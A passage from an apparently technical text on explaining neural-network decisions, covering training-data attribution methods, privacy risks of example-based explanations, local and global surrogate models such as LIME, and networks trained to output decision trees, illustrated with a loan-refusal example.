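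With more data, removing one example moves ε a shorter distance along the curve. For this model, the predicted change is (θ − z)/n and the true change is (θ − z)/(n − 1), so with 1,000 examples the estimate is 0.1% too small. Koh and Liang found a close match between predicted and true changes for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits.

They also showed that tracing a decision to training examples can uncover a cause that is hard to find from the weights. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, and left only four children under ten in the training data, three of whom had returned. The model then misjudged many other children. The cause was hard to find from its weights, since 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the one marking a child. But when they traced the prediction for one misjudged child, the four children in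 the training data each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

### Why the estimate fails in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training reaches the only minimum of the loss. A deep network's loss has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching one. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of several networks. For five networks that classify digits, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. Three causes accounted for most of the mismatch:

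- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from the one around which the influence function makes its estimate.
- H often has no usable inverse in a deep network, so software adds a constant to it. This has the same effect as penalising any move away from the present weights.
- Further training improves the fit to all the other examples, and this change has nothing to do with the removed one.

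Errors from the straight-line approximation and from inverting H approximately were much smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead accurately estimate how the finished network would change if it had to unlearn z while keeping its weights and other predictions close to their current values. The estimates' correlations with that change were 0.81 to 0.99. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) adopts a similar reading for language models. For A, however, how the network would unlearn that loan is a different question from whether the bank would have refused A if the network had never been trained on it.

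Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small image network, but under easier conditions. They continued training from the existing weights and tested only the 100 most influential examples.

Training is also random, so a network retrained on the same loans from a different starting point will give A a somewhat different score, and that difference can hide the effect of one loan. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that the predicted effects of removing single examples correlated with the actual effects only after averaging over many random starts. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 examples from the training data of a small GPT-2 language model.

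Researchers therefore mostly test the removal of groups of examples, whose effects are more stable, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model many times, leaving out a different random subset of the training data each time. For each run, they add up the method's estimates for the missing examples. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual outputs, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means chance. It doesn't measure whether the predicted effects have the right size. It also depends on how much data the test removes, which is 1% in some studies and half in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

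### Cheaper estimates and repeated retraining

#### Tracing over checkpoints

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) track the loss on the record being explained as the model trains. Each time training uses an example, they credit that example with the resulting fall in the loss. If training uses one example at a time, the credits add up exactly to the total fall.

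The credits depend on the order of the examples. Suppose the mean model starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training target, and the explained record has a target of 3. If the model trains on 1 and then 3, it moves to 0.5 and then 1.75, and the example with target 1 gets a credit of +1.38. If it trains on 3 first, it moves to 1.5 and then back to 1.25, and the same example gets −0.41.

The practical version, TracInCP, uses only a few saved checkpoints:

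credit of z for record x = Σ over checkpoints of η·∇L(z)·∇L(x)

Here η is the step size, and the product of the two gradients is positive if a training step on z would also reduce the loss on x. This version ignores the order of the training examples, which Pruthi and colleagues regard as an improvement because another run would use a different order. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

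Pruthi and colleagues tested the method by searching for wrong labels, not by retraining. They changed 10% of the labels in a set of photographs, and the first fifth of the method's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, against under 50% for influence functions and representer points. They object to judging methods by single removals when the data contain copies. The model trained on {2, 2} illustrates this, since removing either 2 changes nothing although the two examples are the whole reason for the prediction. Even so, an applicant who asks whether a loan made a difference is asking about removal. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with a single checkpoint against retraining and found almost no correlation.

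#### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some networks' outputs split exactly into contributions from training examples. The result requires that training penalise the squared size of the output weights by a factor λ and reach a point where the gradient is 0. The output for a record with last-layer activations f is then

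Σᵢ αᵢ·(fᵢ·f), with αᵢ = −(1/2λn)·∂L/∂(output for example i)

A training example contributes strongly to a decision if the network fits the example badly and its activations resemble those of the record being explained. If the original training didn't meet the method's conditions, Yeh and colleagues refit the output layer to imitate the network. This took under a minute for an image classifier, and the refitted outputs matched the originals almost perfectly.

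This measures fidelity, not the effect of removing data. Suppose the bank had fitted only the credit network's two output weights, using two past loans with B's and C's forms, target scores of 2.8 and 1.7, and λ = 0.025. The fitted weights are then exactly 2 and −1. The method attributes +24 points of A's score to B's loan and −27 to C's, and adding the bias of 1 gives −2. Although B's loan has a positive contribution, removing it and refitting on C's loan alone raises A's score to about 1.5, enough for approval, because C's loan then gets a different α. Any exact division of an output among training examples has this limitation, including the ExPLAIND decomposition for AdamW.

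#### Datamodels

A datamodel is a surrogate that predicts one of a network's outputs based on which examples the network was trained on. Researchers retrain the network on many random subsets, record A's score each time and fit a linear formula with one coefficient per example. For the mean model, training on the subsets {1}, {3} and {1, 3} gives 1, 3 and 2. The resulting formula is 2 − (1 if example 1 is present) + (1 if example 3 is present). It correctly predicts that removing example 3 changes the output by −1, because it was fitted to the results of retraining.

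According to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), such methods typically need tens of thousands of training runs. If those runs start from different random weights, the formula describes the average network that the bank's training procedure would produce, which may differ from the one that refused A.

#### TRAK and Kronecker factors

Inverting H is the main obstacle for large networks. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries. TRAK avoids this by treating the network as linear around its final weights and compressing each example's gradient with a random projection. It then averages the estimates from several trained networks. *TRAK* (2023) states that the method requires a differentiable model and depends on how well the linear approximation holds.

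Kronecker-factored influence approximates each layer's part of H with two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For the layer described above, this means storing two million numbers instead of a trillion. Roger Grosse and colleagues used this approximation in 2023 to apply influence functions to large language models.

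High scores need careful interpretation even when they are computed correctly. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticises evaluations on language models' pretraining data for not checking whether high-scoring examples have the properties relevant to the behaviour. It cites earlier findings that the scores mostly reflect surface structure and are poor at recovering facts.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

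*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function without approximating H. It works backwards from the finished network's output through each training step, recording how the examples used in that step affected the output. This requires the starting weights, the order of the examples and every training setting, so an outsider could do it only for a model whose training anyone can replay, like that of Donaghy and colleagues.

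| Method | Needed besides the training data | Cost | Score against retraining | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Final weights | A few passes through the data per output | −0.55 to 0.45 (single removals) | Bae and colleagues |
| Checkpoint tracing | Saved checkpoints | One gradient per example and checkpoint | About 0 with one checkpoint | Lee and colleagues |
| Representer points | Final weights, perhaps refitted | Under a minute for an image classifier | Compared only with the network's outputs | Yeh and colleagues |
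| Datamodels | Training recipe | Tens of thousands of training runs | Fitted to retraining directly | None of these studies |
| TRAK | Final weights of one or more networks | One gradient per example and network | About 0.25 on photographs, chance on Gemma-2B | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Kronecker factors | Final weights | As TRAK, plus fitting the factors | As TRAK | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | Full record of the training run | 3–5 training runs per output | 0.96 on photographs, 0.97 on Gemma-2B | Ilyas and Engstrom |

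The last three rows come from tests that fixed all randomness and removed a random 1% of the data, to find out how one specific network would have turned out without it. This is the right test for A, whose refusal came from one specific network. It puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because they aim to predict the average result of new training runs.

MAGIC computes influence exactly, but influence is still a linear approximation, so for {1, 3} it would again predict −0.5. The curvature it ignores matters more as more data is removed. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 0.91 for MAGIC on photographs with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed.

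A bank that wants to explain 500 refusals this way would need the equivalent of about 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by sending weighted mixtures of outputs back through training, because one backward pass can handle any such mixture. With 50 passes for 500 outputs, their method SPELL scored 0.34 on photographs and 0.39 on short stories, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 for MAGIC with 500 passes. With 100 passes, SPELL reached 0.45 and 0.55. These scores are higher than those of the other less compute-intensive methods they tried, but they are a weak basis for telling a particular applicant which loans mattered.

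#### Long runs and repeated runs

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. For a model with 86 million weights and a training run of about 30,500 steps, the backward computation overflowed and left 45% of the scores unusable. Limiting the size of the numbers fixed the overflow, but MAGIC then scored only 0.17 to 0.22. It scored between 0.86 and 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model. It can therefore attribute what a model learned in a short stretch, but such a stretch covers only a small part of a finished model's training.

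The rankings also held only for the training run that produced them. When the team changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, rankings of the same text blocks correlated at 0.09 or less. A claim that a past loan in the training data caused an applicant's refusal might therefore be true of the bank's network but not of another network trained on the same data.

Patterns across types of data did carry over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. To test whether each type was necessary, Lee and colleagues removed each in turn and continued training. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random data instead. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, which may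 explain part of this effect.

### What outsiders can still find out

All these methods require the training data. With the weights alone, an applicant can make up a past loan and compute how training on it would change the network's score. Pruthi and colleagues consider this calculation valid for examples outside the training data, but it doesn't show that the bank ever made such a loan. Outsiders can also try to infer whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. A positive result would show that the record was present, but not that it affected the decision.

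An outsider who has the data but not the weights can train a substitute, or proxy model, and attribute its outputs instead. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, computed TRAK scores on several proxies for an image network and compared them with retrained copies of the original:

| Proxy | Size relative to the original | Score |
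|---|---|---|
| Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| Same design, narrower | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Very small network of the same family | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Deeper network, different layout | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

Knowing the type of network matters more than knowing its size. Query access adds little, since most scores barely changed when Zhang and colleagues also trained the proxies to imitate the original network's outputs. TRAK depends on gradients, which can differ between two networks even when their outputs are nearly the same.

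Zhang and colleagues also computed TRAK scores from a GPT-2 model that had not yet trained on the text. These predicted the effects of retraining slightly better (0.18) than scores from the finished model (0.16). A TRAK ranking may therefore mostly reflect the data and the network's design rather than what is special about the finished network, much as some saliency maps mostly reflect the edges in a picture. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage for choosing training data, because nobody has to train the model first.

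### Matching text

For language models with open training data, anyone can search the data for passages that match an answer. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025 to do this for its OLMo models. It finds stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training text and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. It needs the full training text and a searchable index, but not the model's weights or gradients.

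A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model produced them because of that document or that the answer would change without it. Common phrases occur in many documents, so removing one document would probably change nothing, as with {2, 2}. Documents that match either of Qwen3's two answers about Richard Feynman's birthplace would be easy to find in any large collection of web text, but they wouldn't explain why the model gave one answer rather than the other.

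Finding no match also proves little. Koh and Liang found that some of the training pictures that most helped a network recognise a fish were pictures of dogs. A language model can likewise learn a pattern from a document and later express it in other words. Lee and colleagues distinguish "corroborative" matching, which finds text that agrees with an answer, from "contributive" attribution, which estimates what the answer depended on. Matching is still useful for checking whether a source supports an answer or whether the answer copies a source.

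### Deciding from stored examples

A bank could avoid much of this estimation by using a network that decides by looking up past cases. For example, the network could turn each application into a list of activations, find the three past applicants with the most similar lists, and refuse the application if at least two of them defaulted. Those three records would be a faithful explanation because the decision depended on them, and the bank could delete one and immediately see the new decision. Prototype networks for images similarly compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures.

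The retrieved loans explain only the last step of the decision, because the weights that determine which applicants count as similar come from training on all the loans. A loan that the system never retrieves for applicant A may still be why it compares applicants by debt instead of income. Finding such a loan requires one of the attribution methods.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, recover a similar account from ordinary networks. They fit a linear model from the network's internal activations to the known results of each possible decision in past cases. They then rewrite the fitted score of each decision as a weighted sum of those results. Two conditions determine how far someone can trust the account:

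- All the weights must be at least 0. Otherwise they can't express how relevant each past case is.
- The best decision must lead the next best by more than twice the largest difference between the fitted scores and the network's. The account then always favours the same decision as the network.

The first condition fails for A if B and C are the only past cases. The activations of the surplus and debt units are 0 and 3 for A, 1 and 1 for B, and 2 and 3 for C. The only weighted sum of B's and C's activations that equals A's is three times C's minus six times B's, which a loan officer would not recognize as a resemblance between A and the past cases.

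### Other people's records

Explanations by example show one customer's information to another. If a bank explains a decision to an applicant by showing the three most similar past applicants, the new applicant learns their incomes and debts and whether they defaulted. Removing the names may not help, because a few unusual entries can be enough to identify someone.

Influence functions tend to select the people who are easiest to identify. Koh and Liang point out that examples the model fits badly have more influence, and these are often unusual. An explanation for the misjudged child would have shown the family the records of the only four young children in the hospital data.

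An explanation that shows training examples can also confirm a guess about a person. Someone who suspects that a neighbour defaulted on a loan could submit the neighbour's details to the bank as a new application. If the bank's system returned an identical past record, that would be strong evidence that the neighbour was a customer, and the record would show whether the neighbour defaulted.

The scores alone can reveal a training record. If someone knows that the mean model predicts 2, that it trained on two examples, and that removing one of them has an estimated effect of −0.5, they can calculate that example as 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. This is harder with real networks, but it is the same kind of leak that let A recover a reference customer's income and debt from two Shapley values.

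Patel and colleagues add noise to feature attributions to protect privacy, but noise can't protect displayed records, because showing a real customer's file reveals that the customer is in the data. The bank could instead show only the records of customers who have agreed, or let an independent auditor examine the files.

The bank could also describe groups, for example by telling A that loans to people with more debt than income lowered the score. This reveals less, and the results of Lee and colleagues suggest that it is also more likely to remain true if the bank retrains the model. It protects people only if the group is large, and a group of four children is too small to do so.

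## Simple models fitted to the network's answers

A bank that keeps its weights, its customers' files and its past loans to itself could still let A submit test applications. Fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs, takes little more than that. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose inputs, either close to the record or spread over all kinds of records.
2. Submit them to the network and collect its outputs.
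3. Fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum or a short decision tree, to these pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. Read the record's explanation from the simple model, for example from its coefficients.

The simple model learns only from the network's answers, so it makes no difference to the fit whether past borrowers repaid.

### Nine test applications

Suppose A combines three incomes with three debts: A's own values, one step below them and one step above. With a step of 2, the network returns these scores:

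| | Income 1 | Income 3 | Income 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Debt 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Debt 6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A linear surrogate has the form a + b·income + c·debt. Least squares sets a, b and c to minimize the sum of the squared errors. On this grid, b is the average rise in score from the left column to the right, divided by the 4 units of income between them. The rises are 6, 2 and 0, so b is about +0.67. From the top row to the bottom, the score falls by 6.67 on average, so c is about −1.67.

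Other steps give different coefficients. The table also shows R², a common measure of fidelity. It equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the network's average score.

| Step | Income coefficient | Debt coefficient | R² | Surrogate's score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | −2 |
| 1 | +0.33 | −1.33 | 0.84 | −1.78 |
| 2 | +0.67 | −1.67 | 0.87 | −0.89 |
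| 3 | +0.78 | −1.78 | 0.87 | 0 |

With a step of 0.4, all nine applicants owe more than they earn, so the surplus unit stays off and the fit recovers the gradient exactly. With larger steps, some applicants earn more than they owe, so the coefficients mix the formula that applies to A with one that doesn't.

The width of the neighbourhood therefore determines what the surrogate describes. With a narrow neighbourhood it describes the effect of small changes to A's form, and with a wide one it describes the average effect of income and debt among people who may be quite unlike A. Neither shows how large a raise A needs. The fit with step 0.4 suggests that no raise would help, and the fit with step 2 suggests that a raise of 13,300 would be enough, but the network still scores A at −1.33 after that raise. A actually needs a raise of 20,000.

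The last row shows that a surrogate can have high average fidelity and still disagree with the network on the record being explained. With a step of 3, it makes the same decision as the network for eight of the nine applicants. The exception is A, whom it scores at 0, just enough for the loan. Anyone can find this error by comparing the two models' outputs for A, but a published average fidelity would not show it.

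### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local surrogate method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It defines the explanation of a record x as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the network, G is a family of simple models such as weighted sums, and each z is an altered version of the record. The list z′ describes z in terms people can read. The kernel πₓ gives altered records less weight the further they are from x, as measured by the distance D, and its width σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Ω penalises the complexity of g. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if g uses more than K features.

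For a text, each entry of z′ is 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if not. For an image, the entries stand for patches of similar pixels, which LIME either keeps or greys out. To create a sample, LIME picks at random how many of the record's words or patches to keep, then which ones, and runs the network on the result. After several thousand samples, it selects K features with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets weak coefficients to 0, and fits their weights by least squares.

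Kernel weighting can't correct for samples that are too far from A. If we weight the nine applications with step 2 by a kernel with σ = 2, the coefficients only change to +0.61 and −1.61. As σ shrinks, they approach +0.5 and −1.5 instead of the local 0 and −1, because the other eight applications are all too far from A.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words a correct explanation should list. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. They also applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanations listed words unrelated to either topic, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. The researchers also deliberately trained an image classifier to tell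 wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 participants mentioned snow as a possible reason for the classifier's decisions, and 25 did afterwards.

These tests show that LIME can find a few strong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the network is highly nonlinear even near the record. The features chosen for the explanation also cannot express some behaviour. For example, no set of image patches can explain a classifier that calls every sepia photograph "retro". Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and showing the result to the user.

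#### Statistics for tables

LIME can delete a word from a text but not the debt from a loan application, so its version for tables replaces values with others. According to its documentation, it draws numerical values from a normal distribution with the column's mean and standard deviation, and categories according to their frequency in the training data. The user can supply the training data or only its statistics: means, minimums, maximums, standard deviations, and the values that occur, with their frequencies.

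All of these describe one column at a time, so a bank could publish them without releasing any rows. Most Shapley values could not be computed from them alone. Because LIME uses only these descriptions, it draws income and debt independently, even if high earners usually owe more. By default, it also centres the samples on the average applicant instead of on A, and relies on the kernel to make the explanation local.

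LIME also by default divides each numerical column into quarters and replaces the value with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sampled debt falls into the same quarter as A's. This changes what the coefficients mean. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, showed that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are on average proportional to the model's true slopes. However, the factor depends on the kernel width and can be 0, so an important feature can disappear from the explanation.

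Suppose the score is 2 − debt, and A's quarter covers debts from 3 to 5. Three samples with equal weight have debts of 2, 4 and 6, and score 0, −2 and −4. The sample inside A's quarter scores −2, and the two outside also average −2. The coefficient for A's debt is therefore 0, even though the score depends only on debt. A follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), proved that with enough samples, features the model never uses get a coefficient of 0, but it also found artefacts for models whose output jumps abruptly.

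#### Unstable explanations

Nobody can derive the right width from the record, so users have to choose one, and their choice can change the explanation. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a classifier of wines with several widths. At 0.1, every coefficient was 0, because hardly any sample except the record itself kept any weight. Between 0.75 and 100, the order of the features changed. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) halved the width for a model trained on 800 German loan applicants, and 20% of the coefficients for the other 200 applicants in the dataset changed sign. Whether an applicant is told that a feature helped or hurt could therefore depend on a setting they don't know about. They also found that LIME can give weight to features that the model does not use in the record's region, as the wide grids do with A's income.

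The random sample is another source of variation. Two very small samples around A show how it works:

- Applications (income 3, debt 4), (5, 4) and (3, 6) give coefficients of +1 for income and −1 for debt.
- Applications (3, 4), (1, 4) and (3, 2) give 0 for income and −2 for debt.

Each surrogate matches its own three samples perfectly. Using more samples reduces the difference between the surrogates, and LIME's software uses 5,000 by default. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that many of these samples may be too far from the record to be informative about its neighbourhood. Fixing the random seed only hides the variation, as it does with sampled Shapley values.

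Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, catalogued 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which aim at least partly to reduce instability. One of them, OptiLIME, chooses the width automatically by weighing stability against fidelity. The best variant is hard to identify because about half of the publications came without code and many compared their variant only with the original LIME. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists instability and the choice of width among LIME's open challenges.

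LIME's inventors also developed Anchors, a variant that replaces the coefficients with a rule, such as "debt of at least 4 and income below 5". Inputs that satisfy the rule almost always get the same decision. Unlike coefficients, the rule shows where the explanation applies. Anchors estimates a rule's reliability from samples, whereas the solver-based method of Labbaf and colleagues proves it.

### One surrogate for every record

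A global surrogate imitates the network over all its inputs, so one model explains every record and the explanation of a given record stays the same between runs. It is usually a decision tree trained on the network's outputs, and the explanation of a record is its path from the root to a leaf. For A, the path could be "debt is at least 4, income is below 5, refuse".

An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, while the bank's boundary between approval and refusal runs diagonally through income and debt. The tree can only approximate this boundary with a staircase, and adding steps makes some paths longer. Soft decision trees, which Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton fitted to neural networks in 2017, avoid the staircase because each node computes a weighted sum of all inputs and turns it into a probability of going left or right. A single node can therefore weigh income against debt.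 The explanation is the most probable path, but even a short path can be hard to read because every node on it may use every input.

Other researchers have built trees on the network's activations. Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues' *TreeView* (2016) groups hidden units that behave alike, sorts the training records into clusters within each group, and trains a decision tree on each record's list of clusters. Liu, Wang and Matwin's *Interpretable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Meta-learning* (2018) applied the same idea to handwritten digits. Their network classified 93.9% of the test images correctly, and a five-level tree classified 92.8%.

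Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the tree is faithful to the network, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it is. The network was wrong on 6.1% of images and the tree on 7.2%, so they could have disagreed on up to 13.3%. The tree also learned from the true labels, and for a new image, separate random forests predict the clusters directly from the pixels. The path through the tree therefore describes a second classifier that doesn't use the network's activations for that image.

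*Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (Liu and Arık, 2020) measures how often a surrogate agrees with the network. The surrogate sorts an image into clusters of activations at several layers and predicts the labels that were common among the training images in those clusters. It gave the same answer as the network on 92.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but on only 61% in a harder set with 20 classes. In the harder set, about four in ten explanations were therefore for a decision the network did not make. Agreement on the CIFAR-10 training images was 100%, so fidelity measured on training data can be much too high.

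### Matching the network but missing what it learned

Even a surrogate with high fidelity may leave out the part of the network that makes it worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The R² between the two models was 0.92. Against the actual costs, the results were:

| Model | R² against actual costs |
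|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The surrogate captured most of the variation in the network's predictions, but not the part that made the network better than a linear model. Its coefficients therefore leave out the reason for any estimate that depends on that part. The surrogate also predicted costs less well than the ordinary linear model, which was fitted without the network's predictions, so the linear model's coefficients are a better guide to medical costs.

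Average fidelity can also hide poor fidelity for whole groups. Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of about 0.65 there and in the top 10%, but 0.29 in the bottom 10%. In the top group, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, so stable fidelity doesn't mean that the network remains reliable. The networks were small, and a more flexible surrogate might have kept more of the network's advantage.

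### A small model for each group

If one simple model can't match the network on every input, several together may. A partitioned surrogate uses a meta-model to assign each record to a group and a small model to score each group. The credit network has an exact partitioned surrogate. For applicants who owe more than 10,000, the meta-model checks whether income exceeds debt. If it does, the score is 2 + 2·income − 3·debt. Otherwise, as for A, it is 2 − debt.

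Krishnan and Wu (2017), in *PALM*, automated this division to help developers trace mistakes to training data:

1. Run the network on the training records and start with k random small models.
2. Give each record more weight in the small models that predict the network's answer to it well.
3. Adjust the small models to these weighted records and repeat both steps until they settle.
4. Train a decision tree to predict, from columns that people can read, which small model fits a record best.

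With 16 groups, the surrogate agreed with the network on over 90% of records in each of two datasets, one of film descriptions and one of payments to medical researchers. Agreement fell as the number of groups rose. With one group, the small model could be a copy of the network, which would match perfectly but explain nothing. The groups also helped locate faults, since 70% of the errors on films fell into one of ten groups. The tree can only use the columns it receives, so it would need a "surplus" column to find the credit network's exact division in one step.

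Dividing the data into groups can also make explanations stable. The LIME variants K-LIME and LIME-SUP divide the training data once and fit one model per group, so every record in a group gets the same coefficients. Amoukou and Brunel instead group records by how much worse the predictions become without each feature, and give every record its group's averages. On a housing dataset, their method needed 34 seconds of preparation, after which explanations took 0.03 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for LIME. Both approaches need the training data, and an unusual record may get an explanation that fits the rest of its group better.

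### Networks that recognise the test

LIME and the sampling versions of Shapley values explain a network's decisions using its outputs for invented records. If those records look unlike real ones, a developer can build a model that behaves differently on them. Researchers have demonstrated this with classifiers that discriminated against real people but whose explanations from both methods looked harmless.

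In the earlier example, every applicant's monthly repayment is exactly one hundredth of the debt. LIME draws the two columns independently, so almost all its samples break this rule. A dishonest bank could use a model that refuses applicants because of their postcode when their data follow the rule, and uses only debt when the data break it. The surrogate would then fit the samples very well, but it would describe how the model treats applicants who don't exist.

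Measuring fidelity on real records would expose this particular trick, because the surrogate's predictions would not match the model's there. Samples that respect the relations between columns would also make tests harder to distinguish from real applications. Both require the real records, or detailed knowledge of them, which an applicant does not have. An auditor with the weights could directly examine how the model treats real records.

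### Using a readable model from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2018 that when the stakes are high, developers should use models that people can read instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. One of her arguments is that if a surrogate always matched the network, the bank could use the surrogate and drop the network. If it doesn't, some applicants get reasons that don't reflect how the network decided, and they can't tell when this happens to them. The bank also has two models to check instead of one.

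Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Many models often fit such data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Liu and colleagues take the opposing view that a simple model can't easily capture a complex process with very high accuracy.

Krishnan and Wu's results fit both views, depending on the data. On the table of payments to researchers, their network reached 82% accuracy and a linear classifier 80%. On film descriptions, the figures were 93% and 81%. The gap can also be large on tables, as Eshbaugh's network clearly beat the linear model on insurance costs. But a linear model is among the simplest readable models, and a more flexible one, such as a sum of curves with one curve per feature, might do better. For photographs and free text, nobody has a readable model that comes close to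 the best networks, so following Rudin's advice would mean giving up much of what those networks can do.

Ribeiro and colleagues offer another reply, that a linear model isn't readable either if hundreds of features contribute to the result. They also value a method that works for any model, because developers can use it to compare candidates before choosing one. An applicant or regulator dealing with a network already in use can't choose a different model, and may have nothing better than a surrogate. The objection is also weaker when a developer uses a surrogate to look for faults, as with the word "Posting", because the developer can check each suspected fault by testing the network.

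The bank could follow Rudin's advice without changing any decision by replacing the credit network with the short rule in debt and income that describes all of the bank's refusals. It could print the rule on the application form, and A could work out what to change without a surrogate.

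## Networks trained to produce explanations

A surrogate has to be fitted from scratch for every new network, and with LIME for every new record. Another approach is to train a second network on many cases so that it can explain a new case in a single pass. This explainer network can take the first network's weights and return a simple model of it, or take a record and return an explanation for that record. Most of the computation then happens once, during training.

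### From weights to a decision tree

Interpretation Nets, or I-Nets, read weights. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, developed a version for organisations that can't release the data behind a network. It works in four steps:

1. A program generates many synthetic tables with two classes. For each column, it picks one of five families of distributions, such as uniform, normal or Poisson, and draws the values from two randomly chosen versions of it.
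2. It trains a network on each table and writes the network's weights as one long list.
3. The explainer learns to turn each list into a decision tree.
4. To explain a new network, a user enters its weights and reads the tree.

For every test in the tree, the explainer outputs a score and a threshold for each column. The test uses the column with the highest score and that column's threshold. The explainer also outputs the probability of class 1 for every leaf. For the credit network, it would receive nine numbers. A tree with two levels has three tests and four leaves, so the explainer would return 3 × (2 + 2) + 4 = 16 numbers.

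Nobody has to supply the correct tree. The loss is low if the tree agrees with the network:

loss = −average of [ d(x)·log g(x) + (1 − d(x))·log(1 − g(x)) ]

Here d(x) is the network's decision on a record, 0 or 1, and g(x) is the tree's probability of 1. If the network decides 1, the loss is 0.11 when the tree gives a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when it gives 0.1. The average runs over the synthetic rows used to train that network, so the explainer learns to match the network's decisions where those rows are common. The explainer needs the rows only during its own training.

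### Trees with and without the training data

Marton and colleagues first tested the method on a synthetic table with two columns. A tree fitted on the network's training data closely followed the network's decision boundary. Trees fitted on random inputs agreed with the network on at most 36.2% of records, because they described a large area with hardly any records and missed a small corner that held many. The I-Net's tree, produced without that training data, agreed on 99.8%.

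The team then used eight real datasets with 9 to 23 columns, mostly from banking and medicine. The table shows average fidelity on test records, both for ordinary trees and for soft trees, which weigh all columns at each step:

| Method | Ordinary trees (%) | Soft trees (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I-Net | 86.2 | 92.1 |
| Surrogate fitted on the I-Net's kind of synthetic inputs | 73.2 | 76.1 |
| Surrogate fitted on uniform random inputs | 72.8 | 82.8 |
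| Surrogate fitted on normal random inputs | 59.7 | 51.3 |

On the medical insurance and heart disease data, ordinary trees fitted to uniform random inputs did better than the I-Net's trees. The comparison on real data also leaves out trees fitted on the training data, so it doesn't show how much fidelity a user loses without that data.

One of the eight networks predicted whether credit card clients in Taiwan would default. A surrogate tree fitted on random inputs predicted that any client who had paid more than 373,000 in a certain past month would not default, whatever their payment history. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had paid that much. Almost all the others fell in a single leaf, which predicted default. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the random inputs but on 25.3% of real clients.

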